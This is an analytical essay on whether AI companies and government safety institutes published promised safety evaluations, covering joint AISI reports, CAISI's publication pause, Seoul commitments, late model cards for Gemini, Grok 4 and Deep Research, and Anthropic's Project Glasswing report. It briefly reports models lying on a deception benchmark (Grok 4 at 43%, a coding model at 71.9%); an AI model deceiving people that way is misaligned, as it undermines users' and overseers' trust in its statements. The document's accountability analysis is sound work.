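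The second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, came out on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) dropped the safeguards tests and kept the other three subjects. In the US cybersecurity test, o1 solved 18 of 40 challenges (45%) when it had ten attempts at each, while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The institutes explain how they calculate their margins of error, so a reader can work out that the standard error on o1's score is about 8 percentage points. A lead of four challenges is therefore weak evidence of greater ability.

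The British test used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On the easier ones, o1 scored 79% and the best comparison model scored 90%. On the next level, both scored 46%. The institutes disclosed that their early copy of o1 had trouble using software tools and that a better-adjusted version might score higher. The early copy also lacked some of OpenAI's safeguards, so the model customers used in December was somewhat different from the one in the report.

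Both institutes had limited time to test the model and expressly declined to say whether it was fit to release. Still, a sceptic could learn from their reports what the testers did, how large the samples were and what might have gone wrong.

### What the British institute publishes now

UK AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute, still publishes, but its posts on a lab's model now usually cover one subject. In November 2025 it wrote about alignment tests on three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In 2026 it published separate posts on the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Judging by titles, its publication list has no joint report with the American institute on a US lab's model after the one on o1.

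The shorter posts can still be informative. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within two weeks. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute gave the number of runs and the computing budget, reported another simulation that the model failed to complete, and noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders. Since the public could not use Mythos Preview, the post was one of the few accounts of its abilities that Anthropic had not written.

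Publishing by subject is faster and probably suits an institute that tests many models, but readers can no longer see the whole programme of tests. Readers could see that the British biology results were missing from the Sonnet report, whereas a post on cybersecurity alone looks the same whether the institute ran no biology tests, ran them and found nothing, or found something it preferred to keep secret. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, partly compensates by analysing results since November 2023, but trends across many models are a poor substitute for a full account of the tests on a single model.

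Government testers also depend on the lab to give them the right version of the model. OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the fix. UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this left the public with only OpenAI's word. The objection is fair, though OpenAI and the institute deserve credit for disclosing that the check was incomplete.

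Labs also publish their own accounts of government testing. Anthropic has written that the British and American institutes examined several versions of its protective filters before it deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that their findings led to improvements. This confirms that the tests took place, but the lab chooses which findings to mention.

A dated change log makes later corrections to a system card easy to follow. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Six days later it expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model reliable in every setting.

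### The American institute stops

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not list the evaluations, so outsiders cannot work out what share became public.

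CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that in 2026 CAISI put the newer DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Politics may partly explain why CAISI published these evaluations, since the results favour American companies. Another, simpler reason is that anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI can test them without a confidential agreement with the developer.

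In June 2026, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. The 2 June order calls for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of advanced models. It also lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter in Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help the whole field.

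The pause was not complete. On 23 July the two governments' institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The joint format of 2024 therefore continued in a reduced form, covering only cyber capabilities and a foreign model that was already on the market.

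By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, said that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that this would let the administration alter or mute findings. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

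The White House did not release the voluntary framework for testing advanced models that it finalised in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

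## General pledges to publish safety documents, and how compliance was scored

AI companies have promised governments that they will publish safety information about their major models, in addition to promising reports on particular pilots and contests. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

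One of the eight commitments was to publish a report on each major release. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes what the reports should contain: the model's significant limitations, its effects on society, the results of adversarial testing, and the company's safety evaluations. Companies could leave out evaluations of dangerous abilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. The commitment set no deadline for a report.

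The 2023 pledge also left companies to judge which models needed a safety report. Companies that signed in July owed reports only on models more powerful than any then on the market. Wang and colleagues point out that for companies that signed in September, the comparison was with their own best model. When OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said the model was "not a frontier model" because its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). That is a defensible reading of the 2023 wording. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had tested and judged safe enough to release, and without a report outsiders could not tell whether the newer model was still below the same risk thresholds.

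At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies and research organisations made a second set of promises. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft signed, as did some that had made no promise to the White House, such as Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, shows that the signatories repeated the pledge to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached that level, including, in the extreme case, not developing or deploying the model at all.

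The Seoul text lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company weighs the benefit itself. Companies must also explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that used no outside testers could comply by stating that it used none.

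### Who met the Seoul deadline

Nine days after the summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 original signatories had not fulfilled the whole commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, summarises the group's tracker as showing six signatories in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six falling short.

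These numbers depend on what the documents contain as well as when they were published. The Midas Project counted xAI among the ten, even though xAI had published a draft in February, because the draft was missing important parts and so did not meet the companies' pledge. A stricter or more lenient grader would have reached a different total. The group found the risk thresholds vague even among the companies that complied.

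By November 2025 more companies had published frameworks, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of 20 signatories that still had none, including all three Chinese ones. The total had risen to 20 when Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined, as MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025. MiniMax and 01.ai, two of the three Chinese companies, therefore signed three days before the deadline of 10 February. That is a reasonable excuse for missing the deadline, but not for still having no framework nine months later.

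The deadline probably had an effect. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. But some companies may have been planning one anyway, and others may have acted because laws on the subject were coming.

A framework is a promise about future conduct, so its wording matters as much as its date. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the frameworks scored low. The researchers concede that this may be natural in a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for readers to tell whether a company had kept them.

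### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that a safety report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model card was missing because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish them in a model card when the model went into full production, after a limited release to collect feedback.

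A few days before Doshi spoke, Google had given the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people. Some restrictions on what users could do remained, so the "preview" label was partly accurate. But a preview normally limits who can use a model, which makes it reasonable for a lab to say it will report to the public before the public gets access, whereas Google used the label after the public already had access.

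The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the delay. If Google had finished its tests by 25 March, it could have published the results, or at least a summary, that day. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested on X that Google either had not finished testing or had adopted a policy of withholding results until the full launch. Doshi's account fits the second possibility, but nobody outside Google could rule out the first, because the card Google eventually published lacked key results.

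That card came out 22 days after the release. It had six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that described specific evaluations and concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. By then people had been using the model for more than a month. Google had also promised a more detailed technical report once the final version of the model was available, and it appears to have published one in late June.

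On 29 August the activist group PauseAI UK published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. The parliamentarians wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they had tested (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Under that definition, Google would have owed its report on 25 March, whatever it called the release.

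Google denied going back on its commitments. It called the suggestion "inaccurate" in April, and in August it said it was fulfilling them, including the Seoul ones. It added that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had rigorously checked Gemini 2.5. Naming the institute answered one complaint, since the April card had mentioned external testers without naming any. But Google also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the release, so the institute's work could not have informed the decision to release that version, though it may have improved later ones. The statements that TIME and Fortune quoted gave no timetable for future reports.

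### Deep Research

OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, also had a 22-day gap between launch and safety report, in February 2025. In that case, though, OpenAI (2025) had said in advance when the report would come, promising in a 7 February post about the Paris summit to describe the tool's safeguards in a system card "before we expand access".

OpenAI promised to publish the system card for Deep Research before offering the tool to more customers. The promise has no date, but outsiders can still check whether the card came out before access expanded. It also gave OpenAI a reason to publish quickly, because the company wanted more people to use the tool. Google instead expanded access first and tied its report to a later stage, whose timing it controlled and which few users would notice.

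The first customers still used Deep Research for three weeks without a safety report. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously before launch, so, as with Gemini, it is unclear why it could not have published the results immediately. Delay is more excusable when a tool has a small group of early users than when it has hundreds of millions, but early users need the information too.

In the same post, OpenAI promised an updated version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for assessing catastrophic risks, "later this year". OpenAI published the update on time, in April, but promised less in it. The company dropped persuasion from the risks it assesses before a release, and said it would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some governance experts praised OpenAI's openness about the changes, while others were alarmed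 by them.

### xAI's late framework and Grok 4

xAI's promise of a revised framework is the easiest to judge, because the company set itself a date and missed it. The draft that xAI published in February 2025 was eight pages long and applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI wrote that it would release an updated version within three months. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes TechCrunch's report that the deadline had passed, which The Midas Project had noticed. xAI dated its revised *Risk Management Framework* (2025) 20 August, about three months after its own deadline and six months after the one it had accepted in Seoul.

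In the meantime xAI released Grok 4, which Musk presented on 9 July in an hour-long demonstration (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). The model came without a system card. Nolan asked the company whether one existed and got no answer (*Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

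The results appeared in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which is also dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, calls it the company's first model card. TIME's article on the British letter, published on 29 August, still stated that xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4. Either xAI posted the card later than its date suggests or TIME missed it, which would have been easy because xAI had not told Fortune that a card was coming.

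The card contains information that users and governments could have used in July. On a test of practical virology problems, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's developer interface and 71% in the consumer version, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI left out questions with images, so the comparison may not be exact. The company wrote that the model's biology abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and called them its area of highest concern. In another test that pressures models to lie, Grok 4 made statements that contradicted its own beliefs 43% of the time.

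xAI judged the overall risk low, mainly because of its safeguards. It had added filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons, and written instructions telling the model to refuse harmful requests. But the card describes the versions of Grok 4 that customers could use in August. xAI had changed the model's instructions after the launch, when users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some questions. The card therefore cannot show how well protected the model was in its first weeks. A late report may describe a safer product than the one people had been using.

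Publishing the two documents did let outsiders compare xAI's conduct with its rules. Gallagher's essay for The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that the August framework barred the release of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on the lying test. A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to coding models, which Gallagher finds unconvincing because a coding model that acts on its own may be harder to control than a chatbot. Gallagher is probably right about the risk, and in any case a company that wants an exception for coding models should write it into the rule before releasing one.

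### Scoring companies against the White House commitments

These cases attracted attention because journalists were waiting for a particular document. Measuring how well companies keep their commitments in general requires checking every company against the same list. Wang and colleagues did this for the White House commitments, scoring 16 companies on the 30 yes-or-no points they had drawn from the text. They based these 480 decisions on what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024.

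Two researchers scored every point separately, citing a source and a quotation for each decision, and the whole team settled disagreements. They agreed on 363 of the 480 points, or about 76%. Because companies earned roughly half the points, random scoring at that rate would produce about 50% agreement, so the actual figure was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vaguely worded commitments, such as the one to "protect children".

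The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Their average score there is 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its table of results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which is listed in the text among 11 companies that scored zero but has full marks in the table. The average is 16.7% if Palantir scored zero and 22.9% if it scored 100%. Both figures are below the averages for the next weakest areas, which were rewards for outsiders who report flaws (34%) and red-teaming (35%).

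The highest score, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that make no such models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so the 53% average does not mean that they broke about half their promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI labs, averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, perhaps partly because large labs publish more in general.

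The score for public reporting, 64%, is more informative, because a company can breach this pledge by publishing nothing. The score combines seven items that vary widely in difficulty. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell them, and 15 listed prohibited uses. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported their safety evaluations, and five reported the results of adversarial testing. These low numbers may somewhat overstate the failures, since a company such as Salesforce may never have released a model powerful enough to fall under the pledge.

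The study's scoring does not account for timing, so a company that published its safety evaluations three weeks late would get the same point as one that published them at launch. The study also does not cover the 2025 disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Research and Grok 4, which all came out after the cut-off date. xAI, which developed Grok 4, also never signed the White House commitments.

### Indices and promise trackers

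*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) belongs to a series, begun in 2023, that measures how much companies disclose about their models, regardless of what they promised. The original 100 indicators cover the resources used to build a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its use in society. For the first edition, the researchers collected public information on ten companies and let each company contest its score. For the second, in May 2024, they asked companies to submit transparency reports, and 14 did, some with information they had never published before.

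That response suggests companies can produce a report fairly quickly when someone requests specific facts by a deadline and will publish a comparison with their rivals. We can't infer from it how many would have delivered a report they had promised on their own initiative. A company could score well on the index after missing every deadline it had set itself, if it had caught up by the day of scoring. A change of method between editions also makes it risky to attribute a change in scores to a change in conduct.

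The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies on safety more broadly. Its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* includes a comparison of seven companies' safety documents, showing whether each company reported tests for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and deception, in how much detail, and over how many pages. The institute found no relevant model card for xAI's Grok 3, and no safety evaluations in the 22-page technical report on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Meta reported that experts had tested Llama 4 for help with chemical and biological weapons, but gave no details or figures.

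Page counts are a crude measure, and the institute sensibly also notes whether each company reported numbers and compared its model with human experts. In one note, it records that Google promised a later technical report on Gemini 2.5. The comparison covers only what each company had published at one moment, so a reader would have to check later whether Google delivered the report.

Projects that track companies' promises come closer to checking whether promised reports appear. The Midas Project's Seoul tracker graded companies on one document with one deadline, and its later tracker, Watchtower, follows changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* compares statements by AI companies and their leaders with what they did afterwards. It covers matters such as lobbying and corporate structure, but doesn't list due dates for reports. It includes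 only cases where words and actions seem to conflict, so it leaves out promises that companies quietly kept.

No published figure shows what share of promised follow-up reports appear, or how late they are. To calculate one, somebody would have to record every promise when a lab makes it and check each one when it falls due. Working backwards is unreliable because a researcher who starts from complaints in the press will find mostly broken promises, while one who starts from published reports will find mostly kept ones. Many promises are also easy to miss. Google's statement that a Gemini report was "forthcoming" was in an email to a journalist, and OpenAI's promise about Deep Research was one sentence in a post about a summit in Paris.

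Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, signatory companies publish an account of what they have done to fulfil it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and the actions it has taken on each, but add that such a page doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

### Safety documents in 2026

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and its model card on the same day, 19 February 2026, whereas the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had come 22 days after the model. A week before the 3.1 Pro release, however, Google shipped an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer, without publishing a new evaluation. Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that the update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had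 scored 31.1%.

When The Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations before the launch. Gallagher suspects that the updated mode already ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean that people used a new model for a week before its card appeared. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Even if Google's account is correct, the jump in the score looks like a material increase, and Google should have published the additional evaluations.

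Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, gives most cards only the date of their latest update, so readers usually can't tell from it how long after a model's release its card appeared. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, which doesn't show that a card was published on 16 April, after three weeks without one. The entry for Gemini 4 Argon likewise gives only the date of an update, 13 October 2026. If Google added each model's release date and the date its card first appeared, readers could work out the delay.

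xAI has published cards for its newer models too. It dated the one for Grok 4.1 17 November 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has the date 7 April 2026. It is unconfirmed whether that card appeared on the day Grok 4.20 became available. The company has also kept revising its framework, with a version dated 30 June 2026.

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, shows why outsiders want these documents early. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, which under its Preparedness Framework should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its users' intentions. In the report's introduction, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, though, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that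 the company had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Because the framework and the report were both public, two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, could challenge this argument, and they concluded that the framework was not ambiguous.

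## Project Glasswing: the 90-day promise and what was published

Anthropic's promise on Project Glasswing had a deadline, unlike most of the pledges to governments. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that about 50 organisations would use Claude Mythos Preview, and promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July. Anthropic expected the partners to search their own code for flaws, test compiled programs without looking at the source code, and run practice attacks on their own systems. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for this work and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

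Anthropic already had plenty to report when it made the promise. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks, and Anthropic's own researchers had used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic could therefore safely promise some kind of report within 90 days, but it was unclear how much the report would contain.

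### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic promised to report what it had learned and "the vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made that can be disclosed". The condition "that can be disclosed" doesn't cover what Anthropic had learned. It could apply to the improvements alone or to the fixed vulnerabilities as well. The second reading is more natural, since a partner might have reasons to keep even a repaired flaw private, though fixed flaws are much safer to disclose than open ones. The promise doesn't require totals, so a handful of examples would arguably satisfy it.

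Anthropic made other promises in April without dates. It said it would work with leading security organisations on practical recommendations for how the industry should change, possibly covering seven subjects that ranged from disclosing flaws to standards for regulated industries. It also said it would reveal the details behind its published hashes once fixes were in place. Its statement that an independent body bringing together companies and governments "might be the ideal home" for such work in the medium term was a suggestion, not a promise.

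In May Anthropic also promised to provide "much more detail about what we've learned" once users had widely installed the patches for the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. This condition is sensible but hard to check, because Anthropic did not say what share of users would count as wide deployment. For software built into routers or hospital equipment, the wait could be years.

### Publications before and after the deadline

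| Date (2026) | Day | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | 3 | A first set of security recommendations |
| 22 May | 45 | An "initial update" with partner results, and a dashboard of open-source flaws |
| 2 June | 56 | An expansion to about 150 more organisations |
| 6 July | 90 | (The deadline for the promised report) |
| 21 August | 136 | New funding and wider access to the model |
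| 6 October | 182 | Results of a partner survey, within the announcement of a new access program |

The May update is the only document before the deadline that gives the partners' results in any detail. It reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had each found hundreds, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

It is slightly unclear who found the 10,000 flaws. Anthropic credits them to itself and its partners in the opening of the update, but to the partners alone in a later passage and in the June announcement. The difference matters because Anthropic was also scanning open-source software, and many of its candidate findings there still awaited human review. Anthropic probably meant the partners alone, since it describes its open-source finds as additional to theirs.

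The update names some of the companies. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. At an unnamed bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

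Of these, Mozilla's result comes closest to what Anthropic had promised in April, because it is a count of flaws fixed. Firefox is also open source, so outsiders can examine its code. Cloudflare's result is a count of flaws found, and the comparison with human testers is the team's own judgement, given without a rate. The number of patches in a Palo Alto release doesn't show how many of them resulted from Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't check the story about the bank without knowing which bank it was.

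Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". The first complaint fits the open-source scan, where maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The update gives no overall patch count for the partners, so readers can't tell whether the complaint applies to them too.

The update did better on lessons learned. Anthropic reported that finding flaws had become easy and that the slow steps were now confirming them, telling the maintainers and getting fixes to users. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. These details are unflattering to a program meant to make software safer, but useful to anyone planning a similar one.

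Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) followed eleven days later. It announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, but did not name them. It repeated the figure of 10,000 flaws without adding to it.

### Was there a July report?

General searches for material on Project Glasswing, run on 6 December 2026, found no separate report from around 6 July. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic published nothing, because a search for that specific report might find one.

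Anthropic's main page on Project Glasswing has two dated notes, from 7 April and 6 October, neither from around the deadline. The disclosure ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual open-source flaws, did not change around the deadline either. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who has followed the program since its launch, wrote in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Anthropic published the ledger on 22 May and first updated it in early September.

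Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) looks back on the program, mentioning the $4 million in donations and help with scanning and patching widely used projects. It also announces $35 million in credits for open-source security. But it gives no partner results and refers to no earlier report. If Anthropic had published a substantial report six weeks earlier, in July, the post would probably have mentioned it.

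### The October survey

Anthropic published the next partner figures on 6 October, 92 days after the deadline, in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In the same document, the company said it would merge Glasswing with a second program for vetted security professionals. Applicants can now request one of three levels of access, and existing Glasswing members move to the level with the fewest restrictions.

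According to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, while Anthropic itself turned up another 5,500 by scanning open-source code from April to October. About a quarter of all these flaws, or over 33,000, had received a high or critical rating by the time of the announcement.

The figure of 129,000 comes from a survey that only some of the partners answered. Anthropic called it "likely an undercount" and expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher", according to the announcement quoted in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

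The first conclusion is reasonable, because any flaws found by partners that did not answer would be missing from the reported total. But that total could also include too many flaws. The partners presumably confirmed their own flaws, and some may have used a looser standard than others. Two partners that use the same open-source library could also have reported the same flaw in it. Neither problem seems likely to outweigh the missing partners, but a survey of this kind can't rule them out.

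The multiplier is much harder to defend. Multiplying by five makes sense if the partners who answered were about a fifth of the total and the others found just as many flaws on average. By July the program had roughly 200 members, counting those Anthropic announced in June. If 40 of them answered, they found about 3,200 flaws each, and the total would be about 645,000 if the other 160 found flaws at the same rate. But most members were new in June and had to meet security requirements before they got the model. If the 160 found only a quarter as many each, they would add another 129,000, and the total would be twice the survey figure.

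Partners do not decide at random whether to answer a survey. A company that has found thousands of flaws has more to report and may be prouder of the work, which would mean that respondents found more flaws than the typical partner. Companies with the worst results may also have chosen not to reply. A few very large software companies could account for most of the 129,000, in which case an average across partners would be a poor guide to those that did not reply. Reuters does not give the number of respondents. Outsiders could at least test the multiplier if they had that number and the date each respondent got the model.

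The survey is weakest on fixed flaws, the subject that Anthropic had promised to cover. Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many they had patched. These partial figures cannot give a total for the program, and partners with a good patching record were probably more willing to share it.

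Anthropic has published a count of the security issues it says it fixed in its own systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported the statement on 30 November. The figure would be more informative with the number of issues still open, but partners could publish at least as much, since a count of fixes needn't endanger anyone.

Two days after releasing the survey, Anthropic was more modest about the program's results. In its announcement of a new security initiative, it wrote that Glasswing partners had found many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). That statement is more informative about the outcome than the 129,000 figure, because a flaw that has been found but not repaired leaves users as exposed as before, and possibly more so if others learn of it.

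### Whether Anthropic kept the promise

One view is that Anthropic kept its promise on 22 May, 45 days before the deadline. It had said "within 90 days", so an early report counts. The update is public, is about the right program and covers all three promised subjects to some extent: the lesson about slow repairs, Mozilla's fixed flaws, and faster patching at several companies. Where Anthropic held back details, it gave a good reason.

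The other view is that an "initial" update can't be the promised report, because the word implies that another will follow. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, points out that the update covers roughly one month of activity. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet fully describe its partners' findings and would say much more later. A reader in April would reasonably have expected an account of the first three months, including what the partners had repaired.

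The dates support this second view. Under the industry's usual 90-day convention, a flaw that a partner discovered on 7 April would be ready for disclosure on 6 July, the day the report was due. By July, Anthropic could have described many findings that it had to withhold in May. Publishing early meant that Anthropic met its deadline but could say little about individual flaws.

Anthropic did not promise a final or complete report, and it would be unfair to read the promise that way now. But the update covered the promised subjects only partly, and it gave no overall figure for the partners' repairs, which is a serious gap. The October survey did not give that figure either. If the survey is counted as the promised report, it was three months late.

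Anthropic could have prevented the disagreement with one sentence in May, saying either that the update was the promised report or that another would follow by 6 July. It could still add such a sentence to the Glasswing page. This would also help with the promises that have no date, because Anthropic has merged their program into another and readers may not know where to look for the rest.

### The recommendations and the independent body

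Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) appeared three days after the launch and calls itself an "initial set of recommendations". It is long and practical, advising companies, for example, to patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours after an exploit becomes available and to rehearse for five security incidents in the same week instead of one. It also asks people to verify each flaw before reporting it to open-source maintainers, and to include a working demonstration and disclose AI involvement in the report.

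The guide touches on at least six of the seven subjects that Anthropic had listed. Its coverage of the seventh, standards for regulated industries, is little more than a note that its advice fits two common security standards. Anthropic had promised to develop recommendations with leading security organisations, but it based this guide on its own findings and practices. Three days was also too short for the guide to reflect much of the program's lessons. Anthropic said it would update the guide as the work continued.

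In June the company was still working on best practices for disclosing flaws to open-source maintainers, so the joint recommendations were evidently unfinished. Whether a joint version has appeared since is unconfirmed. Individual partners have meanwhile made their own contributions. Cisco, for example, published a specification that other companies can copy, describing a system like the one it uses to evaluate the model's findings.

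The August post mentions Anthropic's support for Akrites and Gold Eagle, which it describes as coordinated efforts to fix vulnerabilities. By that description, neither is the independent body that Anthropic had imagined in April for the wider work. Under the October changes, Anthropic now vets applicants for the least restricted level of access together with the US government, rather than with an independent body.

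### What the partners may say

For the first weeks of the program, partners were expected to keep their findings inside it. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 19 May that Anthropic was changing its rules so that partners could share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms. Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before.

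Some secrecy at the start was justified, because several partners use the same software and one that published a flaw in a shared component could have exposed the others. But the old rule also meant that a bank might hesitate to tell its regulator about a weakness it had found, and that the public depended on Anthropic to summarise everyone's results. A partner that thought the model produced too many false alarms had no obvious way to say so in public.

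The new terms came just before the May update. Anthropic's own confidentiality rules could have explained a missing figure in April, but that explanation was much weaker by October. Partners could still have had their own reasons for silence, such as fear of lawsuits or embarrassment, and the low response on patching suggests that many did.

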